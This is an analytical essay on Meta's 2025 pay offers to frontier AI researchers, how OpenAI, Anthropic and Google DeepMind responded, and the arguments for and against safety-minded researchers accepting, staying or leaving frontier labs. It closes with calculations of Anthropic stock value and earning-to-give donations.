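# Meta's 2025 superintelligence pay offers and whether safety-minded AI researchers should have taken them

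## What Meta offered, who moved and how the other labs responded

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire leading AI researchers for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), whose purpose is to build AI more capable than people. Some reports put its pay packages as high as $300 million over four years. It looked for researchers mostly at the other frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

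Some AI researchers choose their work mainly to lower the risk of serious harm from advanced AI. Faced with Meta's offers, they could stay at a lab that professes a safety mission, join Meta for the pay, or decide not to work at any frontier lab. The right choice depends partly on what Meta offered, to whom and on what terms, and much of that is still disputed.

### Why Meta was hiring

Meta's models had fallen behind. Llama 4, its newest family of language models, fell short of expectations, and critics accused the company of publishing benchmark figures that made the models look better than they were. Meta repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. It also had no "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all did, according to Fortune (2025). Meta's best entry on Chatbot Arena, a public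 leaderboard, ranked thirtieth in July, according to Field (2025), in *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money*. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*, noted that most of the researchers who developed the original Llama had left. One AI researcher told her that people did not trust Meta after it laid off about 3,600 employees earlier that year.

Meta could afford very high pay. Its advertising business brought in more than $40 billion a quarter, according to Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, and it planned to spend between $64 billion and $72 billion on data centres in 2025. Even a $300 million package over four years averages $75 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the planned data-centre spending. Researchers were scarcer than money, as industry insiders estimated that fewer than 1,000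 people worldwide were qualified to build the most advanced language models.

In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as part of the deal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff on 30 June. He put all the company's work on large models under Wang, including the Llama teams, the product teams and the older research unit FAIR. Nat Friedman, an investor who used to run GitHub, was to lead products and applied research. Wang was a contentious choice because he is not a computer scientist and Scale does not build frontier models.

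Zuckerberg had also tried to buy whole start-ups. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, refused to sell Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, refused to sell Thinking Machines Lab. After they refused, Zuckerberg hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and, as Shah reported for Reuters, approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines.

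### What the offers contained

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. He invited candidates to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, Entrepreneur reported, and called others. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said on a podcast that Zuckerberg had cooked soup and hand-delivered it to researchers he wanted to hire (Roytburg, 2025, *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'*).

Some offers expired within hours. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, OpenAI's head of recruiting, complained that this left people little time to consult their managers. He first called the practice "unethical" and then took the word back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Head of Recruiting says Meta's hiring tactics "reek of desperation"* (2025). Field quoted an OpenAI statement saying that some offers also restricted whether or how recipients could discuss them. OpenAI was losing the staff and had its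 own reason to object to short deadlines, which leave a lab less time to make a counter-offer.

Much of the confusion about the sums comes from mixing up three quantities. A signing bonus is a lump sum, normally cash, that an employee gets for joining. First-year pay is the first twelve months' salary and bonuses, plus any stock that becomes the employee's own in that time. The pay package is the total over the contract, often four years, and at this level most of it is stock. That stock vests, or passes to the employee, on a schedule, and someone who leaves early usually loses the part that has not yet vested.

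Reports differ on how quickly the stock Meta offered would vest. *WIRED* reported that some packages included stock that vested immediately, so that recruits received more than $100 million in the first year (relayed in The Decoder, 2025). *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* summarises Bloomberg's report that recruits got a signing bonus, a salary and stock, and that the stock typically depended on performance and might take longer than the usual four years to vest. Both reports can be true if Meta wrote different contracts for different people. The difference matters to anyone weighing an offer, because stock that vests at once is close to a cash bonus, as the technology writer Siegler pointed out, while stock that vests over five or six years ties the recruit to Meta. Siegler presumed that Meta would want a right to reclaim the money from anyone who left straight away, but did not know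 whether it had one.

| Sum | What it measured | Origin of the figure | Who disputed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1–1.4 million a year | Yearly pay in many AI roles at Meta | Field | – |
| $10 million or more a year | Yearly pay for candidates from big labs | Deedy Das, a venture capitalist, in Goldman | – |
| $100 million | Signing bonus | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in The Decoder | Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Lucas Beyer, a recruit |
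| Up to $300 million | Package over four years | *WIRED*, from unnamed people with direct knowledge, in The Decoder | Meta |
| $200 million | Package for Ruoming Pang of Apple, who accepted | Press reports, in Entrepreneur | – |
| Up to $1.5 billion | Package over at least six years for Andrew Tulloch | *The Wall Street Journal*, in Shah | Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman |

Altman's figure is the most famous and the least well supported. On his brother's podcast in June, he said that Meta, which was trying to hire his staff, was offering "$100 million signing bonuses" and, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) also reported, even larger pay on top. Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded at an internal meeting that soon leaked. According to Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, he said that Altman was suggesting Meta did this for everyone,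 and added, "Look, you guys, the market's hot. It's not that hot." He also said the terms were not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things". His remarks dispute the form of the payment and how widely Meta offered it, but they don't rule out that a few senior people received offers of about that size. Bort and Temkin noted that most of Meta's named officers already earned $20 million to $24 million a year, so $100 million over four years would put a senior researcher roughly level with them. Beyer's denial was blunter ("fake news") but covered only himself and the two colleagues who moved with him from OpenAI's Zurich office.

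*WIRED*'s report is better evidence because it rests on several people who knew the deals. It reported at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff, but it did not follow that those people joined Meta. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* counted at least 16 scientists and engineers hired from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI, and stated that none of them had been offered $300 million. If both reports are right, the largest offers went to people who turned them down.

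Some later coverage added to the confusion. Wccftech described a $200 million "signing bonus" for Pang, Apple's former head of foundation models, while Entrepreneur gave the same sum as his entire package. None of these accounts is based on a published contract. It remains unknown how much of each package depended on performance, what a recruit forfeited by leaving, and how many people signed at each level.

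The largest reported offer, worth up to $1.5 billion, was to Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines who had earlier worked at both Meta and OpenAI. Zuckerberg and Wang courted him together, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*. He would have received the full amount only with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025) pointed out that nobody, including Zuckerberg, was paying new hires a billion dollars in cash. Stone called the description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", Gizmodo reported. Tulloch turned Meta down, and Axios reported in early August that nobody at Thinking Machines had accepted an offer from Meta.

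About two months later he changed his mind. In October a Thinking Machines spokesperson confirmed that Tulloch was leaving "for personal reasons". He joined Meta and stayed until September 2026, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. The terms of his move are not public, so we cannot know whether he was persuaded by a better offer or by something other than pay. His case is therefore poor evidence both for the view that researchers of his rank cannot be bought and for the view that everyone has a price.

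### Who moved

Zuckerberg's memo named eleven researchers and engineers besides Wang and Friedman. The descriptions below follow his.

| Name | Came from | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning; the o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; later-stage training of models that handle sound and images |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation |
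| Ji Lin | OpenAI | Several GPT and o-series models; the reasoning behind the agent Operator |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Small and reasoning models; led a group for later-stage training |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | Led the perception team; o3 and GPT-4.1 |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT and GPT-4; led work on synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Technical lead for the initial training of Gemini |
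| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Later-stage training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, the running of finished models; earlier 11 years at Meta |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice start-up | Speech systems; formerly a Google Fellow |

Seven of the eleven came from OpenAI. The memo left out others who moved at about the same time. Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, all computer vision specialists, had opened OpenAI's Zurich office only in late 2024. Pang had led the team that built Apple's foundation models, and Entrepreneur counted four AI researchers who left Apple for Meta in July alone.

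Zuckerberg's memo credits the eleven only with capabilities work, meaning research that makes models more powerful, and describes none of them as having worked mainly on safety. He was promoting his new team's skill at building models, so he had little reason to mention any safety work they might have done. But the jobs he listed are full-time jobs in training and running models, and the Zurich and Apple recruits have similar records. The closest to an exception is Gross, who left Safe Superintelligence to lead Meta's AI products.

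According to the public record, the researchers Meta hired were not safety specialists. Job history is an imperfect guide to motive, though, since someone who cares mainly about safety may still train models for a living. It is unknown whether Meta made large offers to any safety specialists, because most of the people who declined have never been named.

### OpenAI: broader pay rises

OpenAI lost the most people. One person familiar with the company told Field that its staff were easier to poach than those of other labs because they felt less attached to the institution after Altman's firing and rehiring in November 2023, changes of governance and a string of defections. In mid-June Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers. By the end of the month Yu, Bi, Zhao and Ren had signed, and an OpenAI engineer, Cheng Lu, called their exit a "huge loss" in a post he later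 deleted.

Chen told OpenAI colleagues in a memo that it felt as though someone was "breaking into our home", and the company began "recalibrating" pay and devising "creative" ways to keep people, Goldman reported. Altman wrote to staff that Meta's conduct felt "somewhat distasteful", according to a message that *WIRED* obtained and Quartz relayed. Around the same time, OpenAI gave its entire staff a week off, which Gizmodo interpreted as a "strategic retreat" in the fight over talent.

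In August, on the eve of launching GPT-5, OpenAI awarded bonuses to about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its workforce, to be paid quarterly for two years. Top researchers would get sums in the middle single-digit millions and engineers hundreds of thousands, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*. These bonuses were far smaller than Meta's largest individual offers but went to many more people. OpenAI gave more in stock, which averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 across a staff of about 4,000, according to Fortune (2026), or some $6 billion for the year. Early employees had also seen the price of OpenAI's share units rise from $67 in May 2023 to $210 at the end of 2024.

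In December Chen played down the role of pay. He said that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and all of them had refused, and that OpenAI kept staff more through their belief that it would be first to build human-level AI than by matching Meta's sums. A count by *The Wall Street Journal*, repeated in Gulf News' *Who is Andrew Tulloch?*, gives his account some support. It found that Meta had contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least ten. But some of those contacted may not have received offers, so the true refusal rate could be much lower than those numbers imply. OpenAI was also raising the pay of those who stayed.

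### Anthropic: no individual matching

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, told staff in a company-wide post that Anthropic would not depart from its pay principles to respond to individual offers from Meta. He described the post on a podcast released on 30 July (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025). Anthropic assigns each new employee a level and does not negotiate it.

Amodei's argument is about fairness between colleagues. If Zuckerberg picks one of two equally skilled people at the same level, as if by throwing a dart at a board of names, his bid is not evidence that this person does better work than the other, so it gives Anthropic no reason to pay them ten times as much. Amodei added that the real damage to a company comes from panic, when managers treat people unequally to defend it.

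One objection to Amodei's argument is that an outside bid is also evidence of what someone's work is worth, so a firm that ignores it is asking the employee to give up pay for the firm's principle. His argument does not fully answer this. It rules out a special deal for the person with the offer, but not a raise for everyone at that level, which is closer to what OpenAI did with its bonuses. It also helped Anthropic that its staff held stock in a fast-growing company.

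Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic for Meta than had left other companies, and that some of his employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg. His account is self-interested but fits what others found. Field knew of at least two Anthropic employees who had gone to Meta, compared with as many as ten from OpenAI. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) gives Anthropic's two-year retention rate as 80 per cent, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Those rates were published in May 2025, before the large offers, so they show that Anthropic already kept its staff well, but not how Meta's offers affected it. A later analysis by the firm Zeki Data covers the period of the offers. It found that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared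 with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Rapid growth inflates this ratio, but a large number of departures would still have lowered it.

### Google DeepMind: faster-vesting stock

Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was milder than the other two. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, he called Meta's approach "probably rational" because the company was behind and had to do something. He accepted that labs must pay rising market rates. But he thought that people who understood the stakes would mostly want to be at the frontier, where they could influence how the technology developed, and that Meta was not at the frontier.

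DeepMind said little publicly about how it tried to keep staff. In an earlier contest with OpenAI, Google gave selected DeepMind researchers restricted shares worth up to millions of dollars each, according to Victor in *Google’s Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab*. It went further against Meta, granting top researchers a special class of stock options that vest on an accelerated schedule, according to Kahn (2026) in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. The sums and the number of recipients are not public. Faster vesting helps Google compete with an offer like Meta's because employees get the money sooner, but it also means they forfeit less if they leave. Kahn thought it likely that Noam Shazeer and John Jumper both held such options. In June 2026, Shazeer left for OpenAI and Jumper for Anthropic.

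Hassabis told Semafor that month that DeepMind still won its "fair share of the top talent". Two months later, current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to get stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 21 per cent went to Meta and 25 per cent to Anthropic.

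## The three answers given to safety-minded researchers

Few of the people who received Meta's offers have publicly explained their choice. The arguments about what a safety-motivated researcher should do come mostly from lab leaders, people joining other labs, and writers on careers in AI safety. Several of those writers published before the offers and did not have Meta in mind.

### Stay at a mission-focused lab

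Amodei defended Anthropic's refusal to match individual offers on grounds of fairness, but he also thought the offers would fail. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said he was "pretty bearish" on Meta's effort and that the company was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely alignment with the mission. He pointed to "selection effects". Researchers differ in how much they care about a lab's purpose and about pay, he argued, so a very large offer mostly attracts those who care least about the purpose. The labs they leave therefore keep the more committed people.

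This is a forecast about which company will do better, and it does not settle where a safety-motivated researcher would do the most good. It may even count against staying, because if Meta was hiring the people who cared least about safety, someone who did care would be rarer there and perhaps more useful.

Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, said the best a researcher could hope for at Meta was to make money, while at Anthropic it was to affect the future of humanity. This comparison is lopsided, because MSL's researchers would also affect humanity's future if they succeeded, and Anthropic's stock could make its staff rich. Mann also left out the worst cases, which someone who worries about catastrophe should compare too. His argument therefore depends on the claim that a safety-minded employee has more say at Anthropic, which may well be right but needs separate evidence.

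Amodei and Mann also had an interest in keeping their staff. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, warned job-seekers about this kind of testimony in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). It thought most lab employees were honest about the good their work does, but noted that labs select people who believe in the company's decisions. Amodei's selection effect therefore also makes his staff's enthusiasm less informative.

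Refusals also have other explanations. Siegler attributed them to a mix of belief in the current employer's mission, belief in the employer's chances of success, and not wanting to work at Meta. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* stressed Zuckerberg's long record of doubting that AI would advance quickly, and suggested that researchers could sense his doubt. Many people at OpenAI and Thinking Machines also turned Meta down, so people could refuse without a special attachment to Anthropic's mission.

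Journalists often supported Amodei's account with Anthropic's 80 per cent retention rate. The figure comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. It calculated the share of each company's hires who were still there at the end of their second year. Anthropic had hired its group between 2021 and early 2023, according to *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025). The last of them reached their second anniversary in early 2025, months before Meta's offers.

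Even for the earlier period, it is weak evidence of the pull of a safety mission. Google DeepMind scored only two points lower than Anthropic. Meta's much lower rate covers the whole company, because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's lead to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and Claude's popularity among developers, and did not mention safety.

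SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), prepared with an Anthropic recruiter, still repeated the number on 29 July, at the height of Meta's recruiting. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) gave no new retention rate for the labs. The small number of known departures to Meta is better evidence. But Amodei said only that he had talked to "plenty of people" who had turned offers down, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

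Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) gives a more detailed case for working at Anthropic. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and was leaving to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He was not choosing between Anthropic and Meta, but his reasons apply to anyone deciding whether to stay at such a lab.

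Carlsmith began with the good that mainly a frontier company can do. It can test safety methods on the most capable models and share the results, show the public and officials when models behave dangerously, set an example that other companies copy, and argue for regulation or a pause with an insider's authority. He thought Anthropic unusually likely to do these things and judged that their value outweighed the harm it does by intensifying the race between labs. When he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, he felt worse about it. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. In one footnote, he added that the thought experiment should include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. In another, he said he was wary of any hopeful story in which the company acts at crippling cost to its own business.

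More usefully, Carlsmith separated the question of whether the company does more good than harm from the question of whether one's own work there does. He wrote that, as a first guess, someone who joins a harmful institution adds to the harm by strengthening what it already does. But a particular job can reduce the harm instead. Carlsmith knew safety-focused people at institutions he thought much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he believed they were right to work there.

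That reasoning does not favour Anthropic over Meta, since a safety job at Meta could pass the same test. It also gives little support for training models at Anthropic, because making models more capable is a large part of what any frontier lab does. The case for that job depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic as a whole does good. 80,000 Hours made the same distinction, advising readers to avoid such jobs unless they trusted the lab's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about them.

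Carlsmith had a stake as well. He showed his post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it and acknowledged that a salary and shares could distort his views. But much of what he wrote was unwelcome to his new employer. He put the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and said that a wiser world would allow none of them to try. One reader replied that the post read as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. These admissions make him more credible than Amodei or Mann, but they also show how much his case depends on other companies pressing ahead regardless.

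Carlsmith also acknowledged that many safety researchers were already gathering at Anthropic, which encourages groupthink and leaves fewer of them for governments, non-profits and other labs. He thought his particular job was worth these drawbacks, but someone with more ordinary skills might add less at Anthropic than elsewhere.

### Take the offer

No prominent writer on AI safety seems to have defended Meta's offers specifically. The case for accepting them rests mainly on three general arguments, which do not all support taking the same job.

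The oldest of the three answers is earning to give, an idea from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. A researcher could join Meta and donate most of the pay to safety groups, which have far less money than the labs. The sum that matters is the resulting increase in donations, which is smaller than the pay package because it excludes taxes, the money the researcher keeps, and whatever they would have donated from another job.

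Earning to give usually assumes a fairly harmless job, such as one in finance. A capabilities researcher at Meta would be funding safety work while speeding up the AI progress that makes it urgent. 80,000 Hours accepted that donating a high salary can do good, but proposed a rule of thumb that people should not take work whose primary effect is to speed progress towards AI powerful enough to transform society.

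The objection is serious but not conclusive. Meta presumably values a researcher's work at no less than it pays for it, so taking the job and donating the salary reduces risk only if a dollar given to safety lowers the risk by more than a dollar's worth of capabilities work at Meta raises it. Meta was already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so one more dollar of capabilities work might change little, while the same dollar could matter much more to a small safety group. But tax reduces the amount available to donate, the researcher's work may be worth several times the salary, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the harm. The argument also fails if the researcher never makes the donations.

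The second argument is that researchers are replaceable. If Meta will fill the post anyway, refusing it prevents nothing and accepting it does little harm. 80,000 Hours found this argument weak. A company that offers someone a job probably expects better work from them than from the next candidate, and high pay suggests that the company is short of talent. If so, each person who accepts adds to the total work done instead of displacing someone. 80,000 Hours also appealed to the common-sense view that a person who believes a job is harmful has a strong moral reason not to do it, even if somebody else will.

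Meta's offers weaken the replaceability argument further. The argument is strongest when many equally good people compete for a fixed number of jobs, but Meta was hiring from a very small pool, and many of those it approached said no. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours had reasoned that one more capabilities researcher hardly matters, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. The people Meta wanted were not typical of those attendees. Meta might have paid the next person on its list just as much for work almost as good, in which case it lost little from any single refusal. But a researcher who relies on this has to believe both that Meta badly overestimated how scarce such people are and that the next person would have said yes.

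The third argument is that safety work is scarcer, and so more valuable, at a less careful company. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) gives the clearest version. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, imagined a company that claims to care about the dangers but where only ten staff take seriously the risk that AI will pursue goals its makers never intended. The ten have little standing and perhaps 3 per cent of the company's computing power. They can still collect evidence of danger, do some research, and install safeguards that need few resources and don't inconvenience their colleagues. "Ten is much better than zero", he concluded. In the discussion below the post, he added that this reasoning does not apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put sensible safeguards in place.

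Shlegeris was not writing about Meta, and several readers doubted that his ten people could achieve much. One thought that almost every useful safeguard would affect everyone else's work, and estimated that the ten would get around 0.3 per cent of the computing power. 80,000 Hours gave nearly the opposite advice, telling researchers to prefer a company that acknowledges the risks and has teams working on them. In its 2024 update, it counted Meta among the companies that did not. The disagreement is about whether managers at a careless company would let safety researchers act. If they would, the first few researchers there are valuable, but the company's carelessness is a reason to expect that they won't.

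Even if Shlegeris is right, his argument covers only people who go to Meta to work on safety, and most of the reported offers were for capabilities work. Someone who joined to train Meta's models would be adding to the work that the ten are trying to make safe. The scarcity argument doesn't justify taking that job, so a researcher would have to argue instead that they would donate the pay or that someone else would do the work anyway.

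Meta now has jobs closer to safety. In June 2026 MSL was hiring Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three founders of the AI security start-up Virtue AI, and other members of their team to strengthen the security of its AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Security is one of the few fields that 80,000 Hours guessed would be worth working in however irresponsible the employer. But these hires came a year after the 2025 offers, so they do not show that a safety researcher could have had such a job at Meta that summer. 80,000 Hours had also heard of companies nudging applicants for safety roles towards other work, so anyone persuaded by the scarcity argument would want the role settled before signing.

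### Work at no frontier lab

Some people concerned about AI safety think researchers should join neither Meta nor Anthropic. They argue that frontier labs mainly produce more capable AI, and that none has shown it can control AI that surpasses people. In their view, progress at any of these labs therefore brings the danger closer, whatever the lab says its purpose is.

They do not think refusing capabilities work solves the problem, because safety research often makes models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers regard it as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. 80,000 Hours agreed that the technique had arguably sped up the whole field, but guessed that much safety research still lowers the risk on balance.

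A safety team can also be good for a lab's reputation. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay that predates Meta's offers, argued that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. If so, a good safety researcher may do harm simply by making the company look more responsible than it is. Opponents of lab work also doubt that insiders can change a lab's direction, because the most sensitive information goes to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets one chance to speak out, and competitors set the pace of development.

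Safety-minded researchers could work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours listed the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, university groups, and non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. Anyone good enough to receive an offer from Meta could probably get a job at one of them, though at far lower pay.

Carlsmith agreed with much of this, including the need for what he called "capability restraint", which means slowing or stopping frontier development, preferably by enforceable agreement between countries. He gave two replies to people who conclude that safety researchers should work only on restraint, and only from outside the labs, since labs have strong reasons to resist it. First, many plans for a pause use it to buy time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and he did not want to rely entirely on plans that would do without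 that research. Second, labs are well placed to provide several things that help bring about restraint, such as credible evidence of danger and support for regulation.

Carlsmith also considered whether Anthropic should simply stop, since it is in a race that everyone would be better off avoiding. He answered in a footnote that some competitors intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so one lab's stopping would not lead them to stop. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, but he was not confident that Anthropic would do so.

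Another reason to work inside a lab is access. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argued that a lab has to notice an outsider's idea before the idea can affect a model, whereas an insider has managers whose job is to persuade the right people to use it. This matters more the sooner very powerful AI arrives. Shlegeris said he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depended on their skills.

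These replies work well against the claim that nobody should do safety work inside a lab, but they are less convincing about reputation. Carlsmith published his disagreements with Anthropic to make his move look less like an endorsement, and he had negotiated the freedom to keep writing. Most employees don't have his readership or that freedom, and the public sees only that another safety researcher has joined.

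This disagreement hardly matters for a capabilities job at Meta, since people on both sides would tell a safety-motivated researcher to refuse. They differ from those who would accept, and from each other, on two questions. The first is how the money affects the causes it could fund and the person who receives it. The second is whether a researcher has influence at a lab with many safety staff, at one with few, or outside the labs.

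## What the money was worth, to the researcher and to AI safety

It is doubtful that the Anthropic researchers who turned Meta down gave up a fortune, though most accounts assume they did, because they held stock in a company whose value was rising very fast. If staying paid about as well as leaving, we can infer less about their motives from their refusals, and a move to Meta would have added less to what they could donate.

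### What Anthropic's stock turned out to be worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares it had promised but not yet issued (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which values the company at about $1.76 trillion on the same share count. They closed at $88.91 on the second day (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

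At the $83 price, Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*. The company's filing supports a similar total. It lists about 1.8 billion stock options and 1.1 billion other stock awards, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed exercise price, here $2.91 on average, so each option was worth about $80, and the options and other awards together were worth about $235 billion.

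The average is misleading because a few early employees hold so much. Cameron cited an estimate that 600 people held more than $100 million and up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. Fore cited a count of at least 400 above $100 million. If 2,800 is right, nearly half the staff held less than $10 million, and the typical employee had far less than $44 million.

Most of this wealth is still in unsold stock. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day and can sell up to another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many can neither sell nor give away most of their stock until spring 2027. On the second day alone, a fall in the share price cut the value of the awards by about $24 billion.

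### Whether staying meant giving up money

Suppose Meta offered an Anthropic researcher a package worth M in the summer of 2025. By leaving, the researcher would have lost only unvested stock. Anthropic later went public at $83 a share, which was k times its share price in mid-2025. If the researcher's unvested stock was worth M/k in 2025, it would have grown to M by the time Anthropic went public, and the researcher would have done as well by staying.

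Anthropic was still private and sold no new shares that summer. Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists the nearest prices, from two funding rounds, as $56.09 a share in March 2025 and $140.97 in September. Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). Adjusted for the split, the prices are $5.61 and $14.10, which makes k 14.8 or 5.9.

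For an offer of $100 million, a size that Meta's executives disputed, the matching stake is $6.8 million at the March price or $17 million at the September price. Employees with options needed a somewhat larger stake because they have to pay the exercise price. Early employees' options cost very little to exercise, but options granted in 2025 probably had an exercise price closer to that year's share price. The table shows both cases, valuing the stake at the 2025 share price before any exercise cost.

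| Share price used for mid-2025 | k | Stake needed, as shares | As options at the average exercise price ($2.91) | As options with an exercise price equal to the 2025 share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.61 (March) | 14.8 | $6.8 million | $7.0 million | $7.2 million |
| $14.10 (September) | 5.9 | $17.0 million | $17.6 million | $20.5 million |

The calculation assumes that the stake and the Meta package vest over the same period and that Meta's share price stays flat. It ignores tax, salaries and any new stock Anthropic granted after the summer. New grants would reduce the stake needed, while a rise in Meta's shares would increase it. The two Forge prices are what investors paid for shares with extra rights. Ordinary staff stock was probably worth a little less at the time, so its true k would be higher.

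The number of people with unvested stakes this large is unknown. The 400 to 600 people with more than $100 million are a poor guide, since many joined early and could have taken much of their stock to Meta. But smaller offers were much easier to match. Matching a package of $10 million a year for four years, closer to what one investor thought Meta was paying candidates from big labs, required a stake of only $2.7 million to $6.8 million. Matching $300 million required $20 million to $51 million. Staying therefore probably cost many Anthropic researchers little or nothing in the end, but it may have been expensive for anyone who received one of the very largest offers.

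Nobody in July 2025 could have relied on a sixfold or fifteenfold rise. A researcher with $10 million in unvested Anthropic stock and a $100 million offer from Meta would have had to expect the stock to rise tenfold on average to prefer staying on financial grounds alone. Someone who saw a 20 per cent chance of a tenfold rise, and otherwise expected no change, would have valued the stake at $28 million, so refusing would have meant giving up $72 million in expected pay. Anthropic's stock was also harder to sell than Meta's and more likely to become worthless.

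Anthropic's share price at the September round was 2.5 times its price at the March round, and employees who could see sales growing in the summer may have expected much of that rise. But even the full rise would have turned $10 million into only $25 million. Given what people could know at the time, turning down a real offer of $100 million usually meant accepting less money, unless the person was extremely confident in Anthropic.

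Such confidence makes it hard to treat the refusals as proof of devotion to Anthropic's mission. Amodei argued that Meta could not buy people who cared about the mission, but a researcher who cared nothing for safety could have refused for the money if they thought Anthropic would win. The best evidence of devotion would be refusals of firm, large offers by people with little unvested stock, but nobody who refused has published both the size of their offer and the value of their unvested stock. The refusals suggest that some of these people cared about more than pay, but they can't show that they cared about safety.

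### Donating Meta's pay

Earning to give depends on the surplus, which is the new job's pay minus the old job's. The following example uses 2025 prices, and all its inputs are assumptions.

| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta package over four years | $100 million | Assumed |
| Value of staying, all in unvested stock | $10 million | Assumed |
| Surplus | $90 million | Calculated |
| Tax on the surplus | 50 per cent | Assumed; tax relief on gifts would lower it |
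| Share of the remainder donated | All of it | Assumed |
| Donations | $45 million, or about $11 million a year | Calculated |
| Yearly cost of one safety researcher, with overheads | $500,000 | Assumed |
| Safety researchers funded | About 22 | Calculated |

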